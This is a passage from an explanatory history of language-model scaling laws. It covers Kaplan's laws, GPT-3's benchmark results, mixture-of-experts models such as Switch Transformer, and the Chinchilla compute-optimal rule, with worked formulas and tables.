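Kaplan and colleagues also found a contradiction in their results. They estimated that avoiding overfitting required about five times more data for every eightfold increase in parameters, but the number of tokens grows more slowly than that under the compute-optimal split. Beyond some scale, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. The two predictions meet at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, to within a factor of ten. The team expected its laws to fail by that scale, and speculated that a model of that size might have learned everything that text can reliably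 teach. Developers have since used several hundred times that much compute, but with far more tokens than the Kaplan law would assign, so they have not tested the idea directly.

### GPT-3 as a test of the law

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, with Kaplan and McCandlish among the authors. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites their analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". It compares RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, with a GPT-3 model almost ten times its size. The two took about the same compute because the GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens, while RoBERTa's compute implies about 2 trillion.

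The full GPT-3 was smaller than the Kaplan law implies. For GPT-3's compute budget, the fitted formula gives more than 300 billion parameters and fewer than 170 billion tokens, but the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens, to see whether the power law would continue for both the loss and performance on language tasks. The loss continued to follow it over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with what OpenAI called "only a slight (if any) departure."

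This was strong evidence that a developer could forecast the loss of a model far larger than any yet built, but much weaker evidence for the advice on splitting compute between model size and data. OpenAI trained only one model at the largest budget, so it could not compare different splits at that scale. Models that are all too large for their data can also produce a straight line, but with higher loss than necessary.

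### Does a lower loss bring useful abilities?

Critics doubted that a lower loss would bring much beyond better next-token prediction. A month before GPT-3, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that successful communication depends on shared experience of the world, which a model trained only on text lacks. They also pointed to results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. One record-holding model was twice the size of the previous record holder but had improved the score by only 1.5 percent. The critics concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* quotes this objection and answers it.

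Kaplan and colleagues wrote that someone still needed to check whether a lower loss improved performance on real tasks, and that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

OpenAI tested GPT-3 without training it further on any task. In the few-shot setting, the prompt usually contained 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new question. In the zero-shot setting, it contained only an instruction. Most of the best earlier systems had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on thousands of examples of the task being tested.

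| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Facts, without looking them up | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Detailed facts from Wikipedia | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SuperGLUE | A mix of language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h | Answers to high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

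The critics were wrong about LAMBADA, where GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent even with no examples, eight points above the previous record. With examples, its score rose to 86.4 percent, partly because the examples were sentences with a blank at the end, which indicated that the answer was exactly one word. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percent, so only the larger models could use the hint. Some LAMBADA passages had also been included in the training text by accident, but OpenAI found that this made a negligible difference.

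Arithmetic was the clearest case of an ability that appeared as models grew. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems about half the time and the harder kinds less than 10 percent of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorisation can't explain much of GPT-3's success. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

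GPT-3 did worse on the other tasks in the table. On WiC it did no better than guessing with any wording OpenAI tried, and it was generally weak at comparing two sentences. The results as a whole were a good but partial reply to the critics, since scale had produced abilities that nobody had trained for, but had done so unevenly.

Many people found the successes more striking than the failures. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-2, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, mostly lacked the ability to learn from a few examples. Average few-shot accuracy across 42 tests also rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. Participants in an expert discussion, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), thought it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several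 expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

By late 2022, at least one critic had turned from whether scaling would work to how much compute it would need. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) extrapolates from the results of Google's PaLM to estimate that perfect scores on a range of English tests would take about 4 trillion parameters and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 800 times GPT-3's compute. It argues that researchers should compare how efficiently different approaches learn. In 2025, xAI trained Grok 4 with about twice the compute in that estimate.

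### The race to 530 billion parameters

Other developers responded to GPT-3 by building dense models of the same size or larger. VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* called this an arms race and attributed it to the scaling law. Hardware fell far behind, and the systems chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) estimated that chips needed about four years to improve as much as the leading language models grew in one.

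| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo (2021) | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| LaMDA (2022) | Google | 137 billion | About 430 billion (estimate) | 3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

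LaMDA, a model for conversation, is the exception, and sources disagree about how many tokens it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion, while *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists 768 billion. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report training compute of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP in *LaMDA*, and the estimate in the table is that figure divided by six times the parameter count. The dataset had 2.81 trillion tokens, so most of it went unused.

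The other three newcomers stayed at or just below GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to the Kaplan law and GPT-3's example. The example may have mattered more, because anyone applying the law with a larger budget would have increased the number of tokens at least a little. The Israeli company AI21 Labs reused GPT-3's training settings (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021, *Jurassic-1*). But its tokenizer had a much larger vocabulary, so its 300 billion tokens covered over a third more text than GPT-3's did.

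AI21 gave Jurassic-1 fewer and wider layers than GPT-3, 76 instead of 96, following a theory that a model of this size should have about 80. The two models had the same average score, 66.7 percent, on ten zero-shot tests. That fits the finding that a model's shape hardly matters, although the two were also trained on different text. Jurassic-1 was up to 23 percent faster at generating text.

Jurassic-1's results also lent some support to the sceptics. Its loss per byte of text was about 13 percent lower than GPT-3's on average, and it was ahead on 16 of 19 collections, yet it did no better on the tests. Some of its largest leads were on computer code and mathematics problems, and lower loss there would help little with questions about everyday situations, even if it reduced the average a lot.

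*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared six DeepMind models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. The largest model, Gopher, beat earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tasks for which a comparison existed. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, only 12.8 percent of those DeepMind had collected, so a shortage of text can't explain why training stopped there.

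Thoppilan and colleagues at Google found that larger versions of LaMDA gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies. Increasing the model's size did much less to make its replies safer or its claims better supported by reliable sources. Both improved substantially only when the researchers trained the model further on human ratings and let it consult outside sources such as a search system.

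Megatron-Turing NLG took the approach of increasing model size furthest. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that they continued the trend because earlier increases in size had brought gains. Training needed about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, or over 10 terabytes before counting intermediate results, so they had to spread a single copy of the model across 280 Nvidia A100 chips.

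Microsoft and Nvidia's run took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute by the 6ND rule. Scaling GPT-3 up by that factor in the Kaplan law's proportions would have given about 360 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia instead tripled the parameters and used fewer tokens than OpenAI had. Their model's 530 billion parameters were still fewer than the 650 billion or more that the fitted formula gives for this budget, because GPT-3 had also been smaller than the formula gives for its compute.

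The improvement over GPT-3 was modest. Few-shot scores rose from 86.4 to 87.2 on LAMBADA and by one to three points on four other tests of reading and common sense. The gain on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, was larger, at about seven points. Small gains were to be expected, since under the compute law 2.7 times the compute lowers the loss by only 5 percent. The run also used almost exactly the 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down.

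Smith and colleagues called their model the largest "monolithic" transformer because mixture-of-experts models already had more parameters in total. They considered it unclear whether those models used their parameters as effectively.

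## Switch Transformer and the first trillion parameters

In January 2021, while other developers were building dense models to match GPT-3, Google published a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) built on the power laws of Kaplan and colleagues for parameters, data and compute. It proposed increasing a fourth quantity, the number of parameters at a constant amount of compute per token.

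In an ordinary transformer layer, attention relates the tokens to one another, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. These feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters. A Switch layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, which have the same shape but different parameters. A small router picks one expert for each token, so extra experts add parameters but hardly any arithmetic.

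### Eight tokens and four experts

Suppose a layer with four experts receives the eight tokens of "The cat sat on the mat and slept". The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the list of numbers that represents a token gives a score, h, for each expert, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / (e^(h₁) + e^(h₂) + e^(h₃) + e^(h₄))

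With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| cat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| sat | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| on | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| the | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| mat | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| and | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| slept | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
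| Average probability (P) | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.2375 | 0.1625 | |
| Share of tokens (f) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | |

The layer sends each token to the expert with the highest probability and multiplies that expert's output by that probability. For "cat", the result is 0.7 times expert 2's output.

This multiplication makes it possible to train the router. The choice of expert is all or nothing, so a slight change in the router's parameters usually leaves it the same and the choice alone provides no gradient for training. The same change does alter the probability slightly, so the training algorithm can calculate whether a value above or below 0.7 would have lowered the loss.

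Earlier mixture-of-experts models sent each token to at least two experts, because Shazeer and others had conjectured in 2017 that a router could learn only by comparing them. The Switch Transformer showed that one expert per token was enough. In a test with 128 experts per layer, a Switch model reached a target loss in 63 hours, compared with 69 hours for the fastest two-expert version and 131 for T5-Large, a dense Google model.

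The next step caps each expert's load. The experts are on different chips, and Google's TPU chips need to know in advance how many tokens each expert will process. The cap is:

capacity = (tokens / experts) × capacity factor

With a capacity factor of 1, each expert in the example has room for two tokens. The router assigns four tokens to expert 1, which processes "The" and "on" but has no room for "the" and "and". Those two skip the experts and continue to the next layer through a bypass that transformers already have, even though expert 4 has two empty places. Raising the factor to 1.5 makes room for three tokens per expert, so the layer drops only "and", but five of its 12 places are now empty and waste memory and computation.

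In the real models, the layers typically dropped fewer than 1 percent of tokens. Fedus and colleagues tried sending these tokens to their second-choice expert but saw no benefit. They suspected that experts do poorly on tokens they have not learned to handle.

A router left to itself tends to favour a few experts, which then receive most of the tokens while the others learn little. To prevent this, training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

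balancing loss = 0.01 × number of experts × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + f₃P₃ + f₄P₄)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert. The penalty in the example is 0.0116, compared with 0.0100 for perfectly even use. Raising P₁ increases the penalty at a rate of 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02, while raising P₄ adds nothing, because no tokens were sent to expert 4. Training therefore shifts probability from expert 1 towards expert 4. The token "and" would probably be the first to switch, because the router gave it similar probabilities for the two experts, 0.4 for expert 1 and 0.3 for expert 4.

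### Diminishing returns from more experts

Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5, a family of dense models that learn by filling in missing pieces of text. (Their losses are therefore not comparable with GPT-3's.) They started from T5-Base, which has 223 million parameters, and added experts while keeping the arithmetic per token about the same:

| Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
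| 223 million (dense) | 1.636 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
| 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

The early gains were large. A version with 64 experts reached T5-Base's loss at 450,000 training steps after only 60,000 steps, in about a seventh of the time. It was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. But the last doubling in the table, from 7.4 to 14.7 billion parameters, lowered the loss by only 0.005, so adding experts alone would not have lowered it much further with a base model this small.

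### Switch-C and Switch-XXL

The team then built two much larger models. Switch-XXL adds experts to T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, but does the same amount of arithmetic as that model. Switch-C has far more experts in a narrower, shallower network.

| | T5-XXL | Switch-XXL | Switch-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 11 billion | 395 billion | 1,571 billion |
| Experts per expert layer | None | 64 | 2,048 |
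| Layers with experts | None | Every second | All |
| FLOP per sequence, forward pass | 6.3 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 890 billion |
| Loss after 250,000 steps | 1.147 | 1.086 | 1.096 |
| Loss after 500,000 steps | 1.095 | 1.008 | 1.043 |

Almost all of Switch-C's parameters are in its experts. Each expert has two matrices of 2,080 by 6,144 numbers, or 25.6 million parameters. The network has 15 layers that read the input and 15 that write the output, with 2,048 experts in each layer, for a total of 1.57 trillion parameters. The active parameters, including those for attention, number about 1.5 billion, a thousandth of the total.

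Switch-C reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL on the same computing resources. It needed about half as many steps, since the table shows that its loss after 250,000 steps was almost the same as T5-XXL's after 500,000. The remaining factor of two implies that each step took about half as long, although it involved only a seventh of the arithmetic. Moving tokens between chips probably took up much of the time that the reduced arithmetic could have saved.

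Switch-XXL had the lowest loss of the three but was sometimes unstable during training. Routing makes instability more likely because a token can jump abruptly from one expert to another. The team had stabilized smaller models by starting the parameters at smaller values and doing the router's arithmetic at higher numerical precision. These remedies were not enough for Switch-XXL, and the team did not train it for the full million steps that T5-XXL had received. Switch-C, with four times as many parameters, trained stably. The instability seems to have come with Switch-XXL's heavier computation per token rather than its parameter count, though this comparison involves only two models.

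The larger model, Switch-C, also scored lower on SQuAD, a test in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. After further training on the task, Switch-C matched 87.7 percent of the answers exactly, and Switch-XXL matched 89.6 percent. Fedus and colleagues called this a striking anomaly, because the two models had similar losses, and suggested that the amount of compute per token also mattered. But Switch-C's loss was 0.035 higher at 500,000 steps, which is two thirds of the amount by which T5-XXL's loss fell in its second 250,000 steps, so the higher loss may explain some of Switch-C's lower score.

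A comparison with T5-XXL further supports the idea that parameters and compute contribute different things. Switch-XXL did better on three tests of factual recall, including TriviaQA, where it scored 47.5 to T5-XXL's 42.9. On SuperGLUE, which relies more on reasoning, it scored 87.5 to T5-XXL's 89.3, despite a lower loss and 36 times as many parameters. Training on only half as much text may have lowered its scores, but the pattern is what one would expect if extra experts mainly store facts, while harder problems need more computation on each token.

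Total parameter count is a poor measure of a mixture-of-experts model's quality. Switch-C has four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL but had a worse loss and a lower SQuAD score. Compute per token is not a sufficient measure either, since Switch-XXL had a clearly lower loss than T5-XXL while using the same amount.

Each expert also processes only a small part of the training text. Switch-C processed roughly 500 billion tokens in 500,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or about 250 million tokens per expert if spread evenly. A dense model would have used every parameter on all 500 billion.

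At two bytes per parameter, Switch-C needs more than 3 terabytes of memory, which makes it awkward to use. Fedus and colleagues tried distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's predictions. A distilled dense model with 223 million parameters kept only 28 percent of a 14.7-billion-parameter Switch model's improvement over the same dense model trained without distillation. That is still a useful gain for a model one sixty-sixth the size.

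### Which trillion-parameter model was first?

*Trillions of Parameters*, a review of AI in 2021, calls Switch Transformer "the first published work to exceed a trillion parameters". An earlier Google paper, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), described a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters that translates 100 languages into English. Each expert layer had 2,048 experts, and each token went to at most two of them.

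The 600-billion-parameter model scored an average of 44.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters scored 36.9 and took more than ten times as much chip time to train. Increasing the parameter count 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, raised the chip time needed for training only 3.6-fold.

The team also trained a deeper version with a trillion parameters and 61,440 experts in total. It had used full 32-bit precision for the smaller models, but for this one it switched the calculations between layers to a less precise number format. Training required "careful and manual diagnostics", and the team left out the translation results because of numerical instability. Google therefore had a trillion-parameter model in June 2020, seven months before Switch Transformer. Fedus and colleagues dealt with a closely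 related problem by keeping only the router's arithmetic at high precision. In their test, a 32-expert model failed to train in the less precise format but trained normally with this change.

Recommendation systems may also have been among the first models to reach a trillion parameters. Social networks and online shops use them to predict, for example, whether a user will click on a post or an advertisement. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes systems with 12 trillion parameters that Facebook, now Meta, used in its products. Epoch AI found no larger model of any kind for its 2021 study.

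Most of those parameters are in lookup tables. One table might have a row of numbers for each user, and another might have a row for each page. To make a prediction, the system fetches the relevant rows, combines them and passes the result to a much smaller dense network. Training adjusts the rows, so they count as parameters. Each new user adds a row without increasing the computation needed for anyone else's predictions. Like an expert model, the system uses a tiny fraction of its parameters for each prediction, but it needs no router because the user's identity determines which row to fetch.

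Mudigere and colleagues first published the 12-trillion figure in April 2021, three months after Switch Transformer. Facebook may well have passed a trillion before that. *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale*, a Facebook paper from November 2020, mentions lookup tables growing to multiple terabytes. A trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so such tables could have held that many, but the paper gives no parameter count.

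Several other trillion-parameter models appeared during 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, on 1 June. According to Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the work, it could understand and generate text and images, in Chinese and English. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) said it had broken Switch Transformer's record, which it did by about 11 percent. Tang called it "the first trillion scale model in China and the largest in the world", as quoted in AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021). It was the largest only among language models, since Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter systems were already public. Whether it was the first in China is also open to dispute, because the Chinese company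 Alibaba published a trillion-parameter version of M6, its text-and-image model, at almost the same time. By the autumn Alibaba had a version of M6 with 10 trillion parameters.

In December Google followed with GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion parameters, about 97 billion of them active on each token. It had fewer total parameters than Switch-C but used dozens of times as many on each token. It also outscored GPT-3 on average across 29 language tests, with about half as much compute per token. As a language model, it was a more serious competitor to GPT-3 than Switch-C was.

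The answer to who was first therefore depends on the definition:

| Definition | First among these systems |
|---|---|
| Any trillion-parameter neural network described in a paper | The larger GShard model, June 2020 |
| The same, with published results | Switch-C, January 2021 |
| A language model trained on general text | Switch-C, January 2021 |
| A system in commercial use | Facebook's recommendation systems, documented in April 2021 and possibly older |
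| A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token | None |

Switch Transformer has the best claim to being the first trillion-parameter model in the usual sense of a language model with published results. The last row matters more for scaling laws, because the Kaplan law describes dense models, and a dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed several hundred times as much arithmetic per token as Switch-C. Passing a trillion parameters with a sparse model was an achievement in engineering and model design, but it did not test the law's prediction for a dense model of that size.

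### Do experts stop helping as models grow?

A year after Switch Transformer, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models and found that the benefit of experts shrinks as the underlying model grows. For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), they trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts per layer. They compared three routing methods. The first used a learned router with a procedure that keeps the load even across experts, the second trained the router by rewarding good choices, and the third assigned each token by a fixed rule based on its number in the vocabulary.

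A simplified form of their law is:

log(loss) = a × log(N) + b × log(E) + c × log(N) × log(E) + d

For a model with N active parameters and E experts, the slope of log(loss) with respect to log(E) is b + c × log(N). Adding experts lowers the loss because b is negative, but it helps less as N grows because c is positive. With the load-balanced router, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4 percent in the smallest models and 1.3 percent in those with 1.3 billion active parameters.

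The slope reaches zero when log(N) = −b/c, and beyond that size adding experts no longer helps. For the load-balanced router, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the cut-off is about 10¹² active parameters, or 937 billion with unrounded coefficients. The cut-offs for the other two methods are 85 billion and 83 billion.

These numbers are very uncertain. The highest is about 700 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and Clark and colleagues note that changing the second decimal place of b shifts a cut-off by orders of magnitude. They also trained one larger model, with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, which was still substantially better than a dense model of the same size. They recommended using experts in any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters and expected the benefit to last beyond 900 billion.

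The same work proposes measuring an expert model by the size of the dense model that would have the same loss, rather than by its raw parameter count. By this measure, a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts is equivalent to a dense one with 370 million. The figure depends on the text used to measure the loss, and is 284 million on LAMBADA and 535 million on The Pile, a broad collection of text.

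The main objection to the cut-offs is that Clark and colleagues trained every model in the fit on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that this left the larger models badly undertrained, and that expert models suffer more from short training than dense ones do. Clark and colleagues had warned that the cut-offs would rise with more tokens. In a side experiment, they trained models with 15 million active parameters on four times as much text, and the loss fell more for the 512-expert model (by 0.07) than for the dense one (by 0.05). *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) likewise finds that expert models start more slowly and overtake dense ones later in training.

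Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments, varying the size of the experts and training on 16 to 130 billion tokens. When they chose the best model size and number of tokens for each compute budget, the advantage of expert models over dense ones grew with scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, an expert model matched a dense model trained with 20 times the compute, and beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the predicted factor was more than 40. The largest model in these experiments had 3.7 billion parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation, as the DeepMind cut-offs were. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) surveys later laws and notes that they treat total and active parameters as separate variables.

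Krajewski and colleagues accept that dense models eventually overtake expert models if model size grows while training length stays fixed, and they use this to explain the DeepMind result. But their own fitted formulas don't predict that dense models will overtake. For training on 130 billion tokens, the formulas give a loss that approaches about 1.19 with experts and 1.51 without them as model size increases, so expert models would stay ahead. Fixed training length is still a good reason to distrust the cut-offs, but it may not fully explain the result. Neither group trained models anywhere near the size of the highest cut-off.

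## Chinchilla and the 2022 scaling law

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, another team at DeepMind, published a study that varied the number of training tokens as well as the model's size, unlike the study by Clark and colleagues. They trained more than 400 dense language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, a rule that became the Chinchilla law.

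Under the law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens. The team read the Kaplan law as prescribing 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. The new law implied that DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was about four times too large for its compute. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

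### Three estimates of the best split

The experiments required careful control of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that the parameters change a lot early in training and only slightly at the end. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold over each run and matched this schedule to the run's length. When the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run, the final loss was noticeably higher. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which partly explains why the two laws disagree.

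For one method, the team trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute used. At 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. These points form the lower envelope of the curves. Fitting a power law to model size N and compute C at these points gave N ∝ C^0.50.

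Another method fixed the compute in advance. The team chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the smaller models more tokens. On a chart of final loss against model size, the results for each budget formed a valley. Models on the left of the valley were too small, and those on the right had seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.49. This is probably the most widely used method today. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek among its users, and shows that the method is biased because the valleys are not exact parabolas.

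The last method fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs. It gave an exponent of 0.46.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Increase in N for 100 times the compute | Increase in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5-fold | 10.5-fold |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8-fold | 12-fold |
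| Kaplan law | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29-fold | 3.5-fold |

All three exponents are far from Kaplan's 0.73, but the small differences among them matter over a long extrapolation. Gopher used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. For that much compute, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size at 67 billion parameters from the training curves, 63 billion from the fixed budgets and 40 billion from the formula.

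The team also compared the old and new laws directly by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. For that much compute, the optimal size is 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under the training-curve method. The two models were close to these sizes and had the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller one finished with the lower loss. The team then repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other kinds of text. The exponent for N was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code, though each exponent was fitted to only four compute budgets.

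### A formula for the loss

The formula has three parts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, it becomes:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term, 1.69, estimates the loss of a perfect predictor, a floor that Kaplan's power laws lack. The parameter term, 406.4 / N^0.34, is the amount by which the loss of even a perfectly trained model with N parameters exceeds that floor. The token term, 410.7 / D^0.28, is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

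Theory suggests exponents of about 0.5 for both terms, at least for simple two-layer networks and this kind of step-by-step training. The fitted exponents are lower, as Baidu's were in 2017, so the loss falls more slowly than theory suggests. Using ten times as many parameters cuts the parameter term by 54 percent, and using ten times as many tokens cuts the token term by 48 percent.

The best split follows from the formula and the rule that C = 6ND, by the same reasoning as for the Kaplan law. If a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and trains it on 1 percent fewer tokens, the parameter term falls by 0.34 percent and the token term rises by 0.28 percent. The two changes cancel when:

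0.34 × (parameter term) = 0.28 × (token term)

The token term is then about 1.2 times the parameter term, whatever the budget. Writing the same condition with letters, replacing D with C / (6N) and solving for N gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β were equal, both exponents on compute would be one half. Here β is a little smaller, so the token term shrinks more slowly and tokens have to grow slightly faster than parameters.

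The calculated model size is sensitive to rounding in the constants. For Gopher's compute of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the published constants give 32 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues used more precise exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, which they found in comments in the source files of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. With these exponents, the calculation gives 40 billion.

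### What Gopher and Chinchilla lost to each term

The formula shows how much of a model's loss came from having too few parameters and how much from having too little text. The table uses the published constants. Its last two rows are hypothetical models trained with the same compute as Gopher.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Token term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
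| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Best split by the formula | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.93 |
| A much smaller model | 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.162 | 0.095 | 1.95 |

Gopher's token term was almost five times its parameter term, whereas the best ratio is 1.2. It already had so many parameters that adding more would barely have helped. Even with infinitely many, its predicted loss after 300 billion tokens would have been 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. With the more precise exponents, a model trained on that much text could match Chinchilla, but it would need more than 100 trillion parameters. Chinchilla's parameter term was 0.03 higher than Gopher's, but its token term was 0.09 lower.

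Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that the difference of about 0.06 in total loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the same formula, a developer who split compute optimally between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute DeepMind used.

Near the best split, though, model size has little effect on predicted loss. Chinchilla is more than twice the size the formula recommends, yet its predicted loss is within 0.01 of the minimum. The 10-billion-parameter model would do nearly as well and use a seventh as much compute per token to run. This is why later developers often trained small models well past the compute-optimal point.

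Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the optimal model size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters and chose the upper end, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than all of MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news and code that DeepMind had used for Gopher. The sizes Rae and colleagues list for MassiveText's parts add up to 2.35 trillion tokens.

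### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

When parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. That number depends on the constants in front of the two power laws as well as on their exponents. In the training-curve results it is about 20. A model with 400 million parameters should train on 8.0 billion tokens, one with a billion on 20.2 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion. Chinchilla was trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

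This turns the law into a sum that anyone can do. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and the best model size is:

N = √(C / 120)

For GPT-3's compute budget, the formula gives a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. OpenAI had used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Under the formula, doubling the size of a compute-optimal model takes four times the compute, up from about 2.6 times under the Kaplan law, because the larger model also needs twice as much text.

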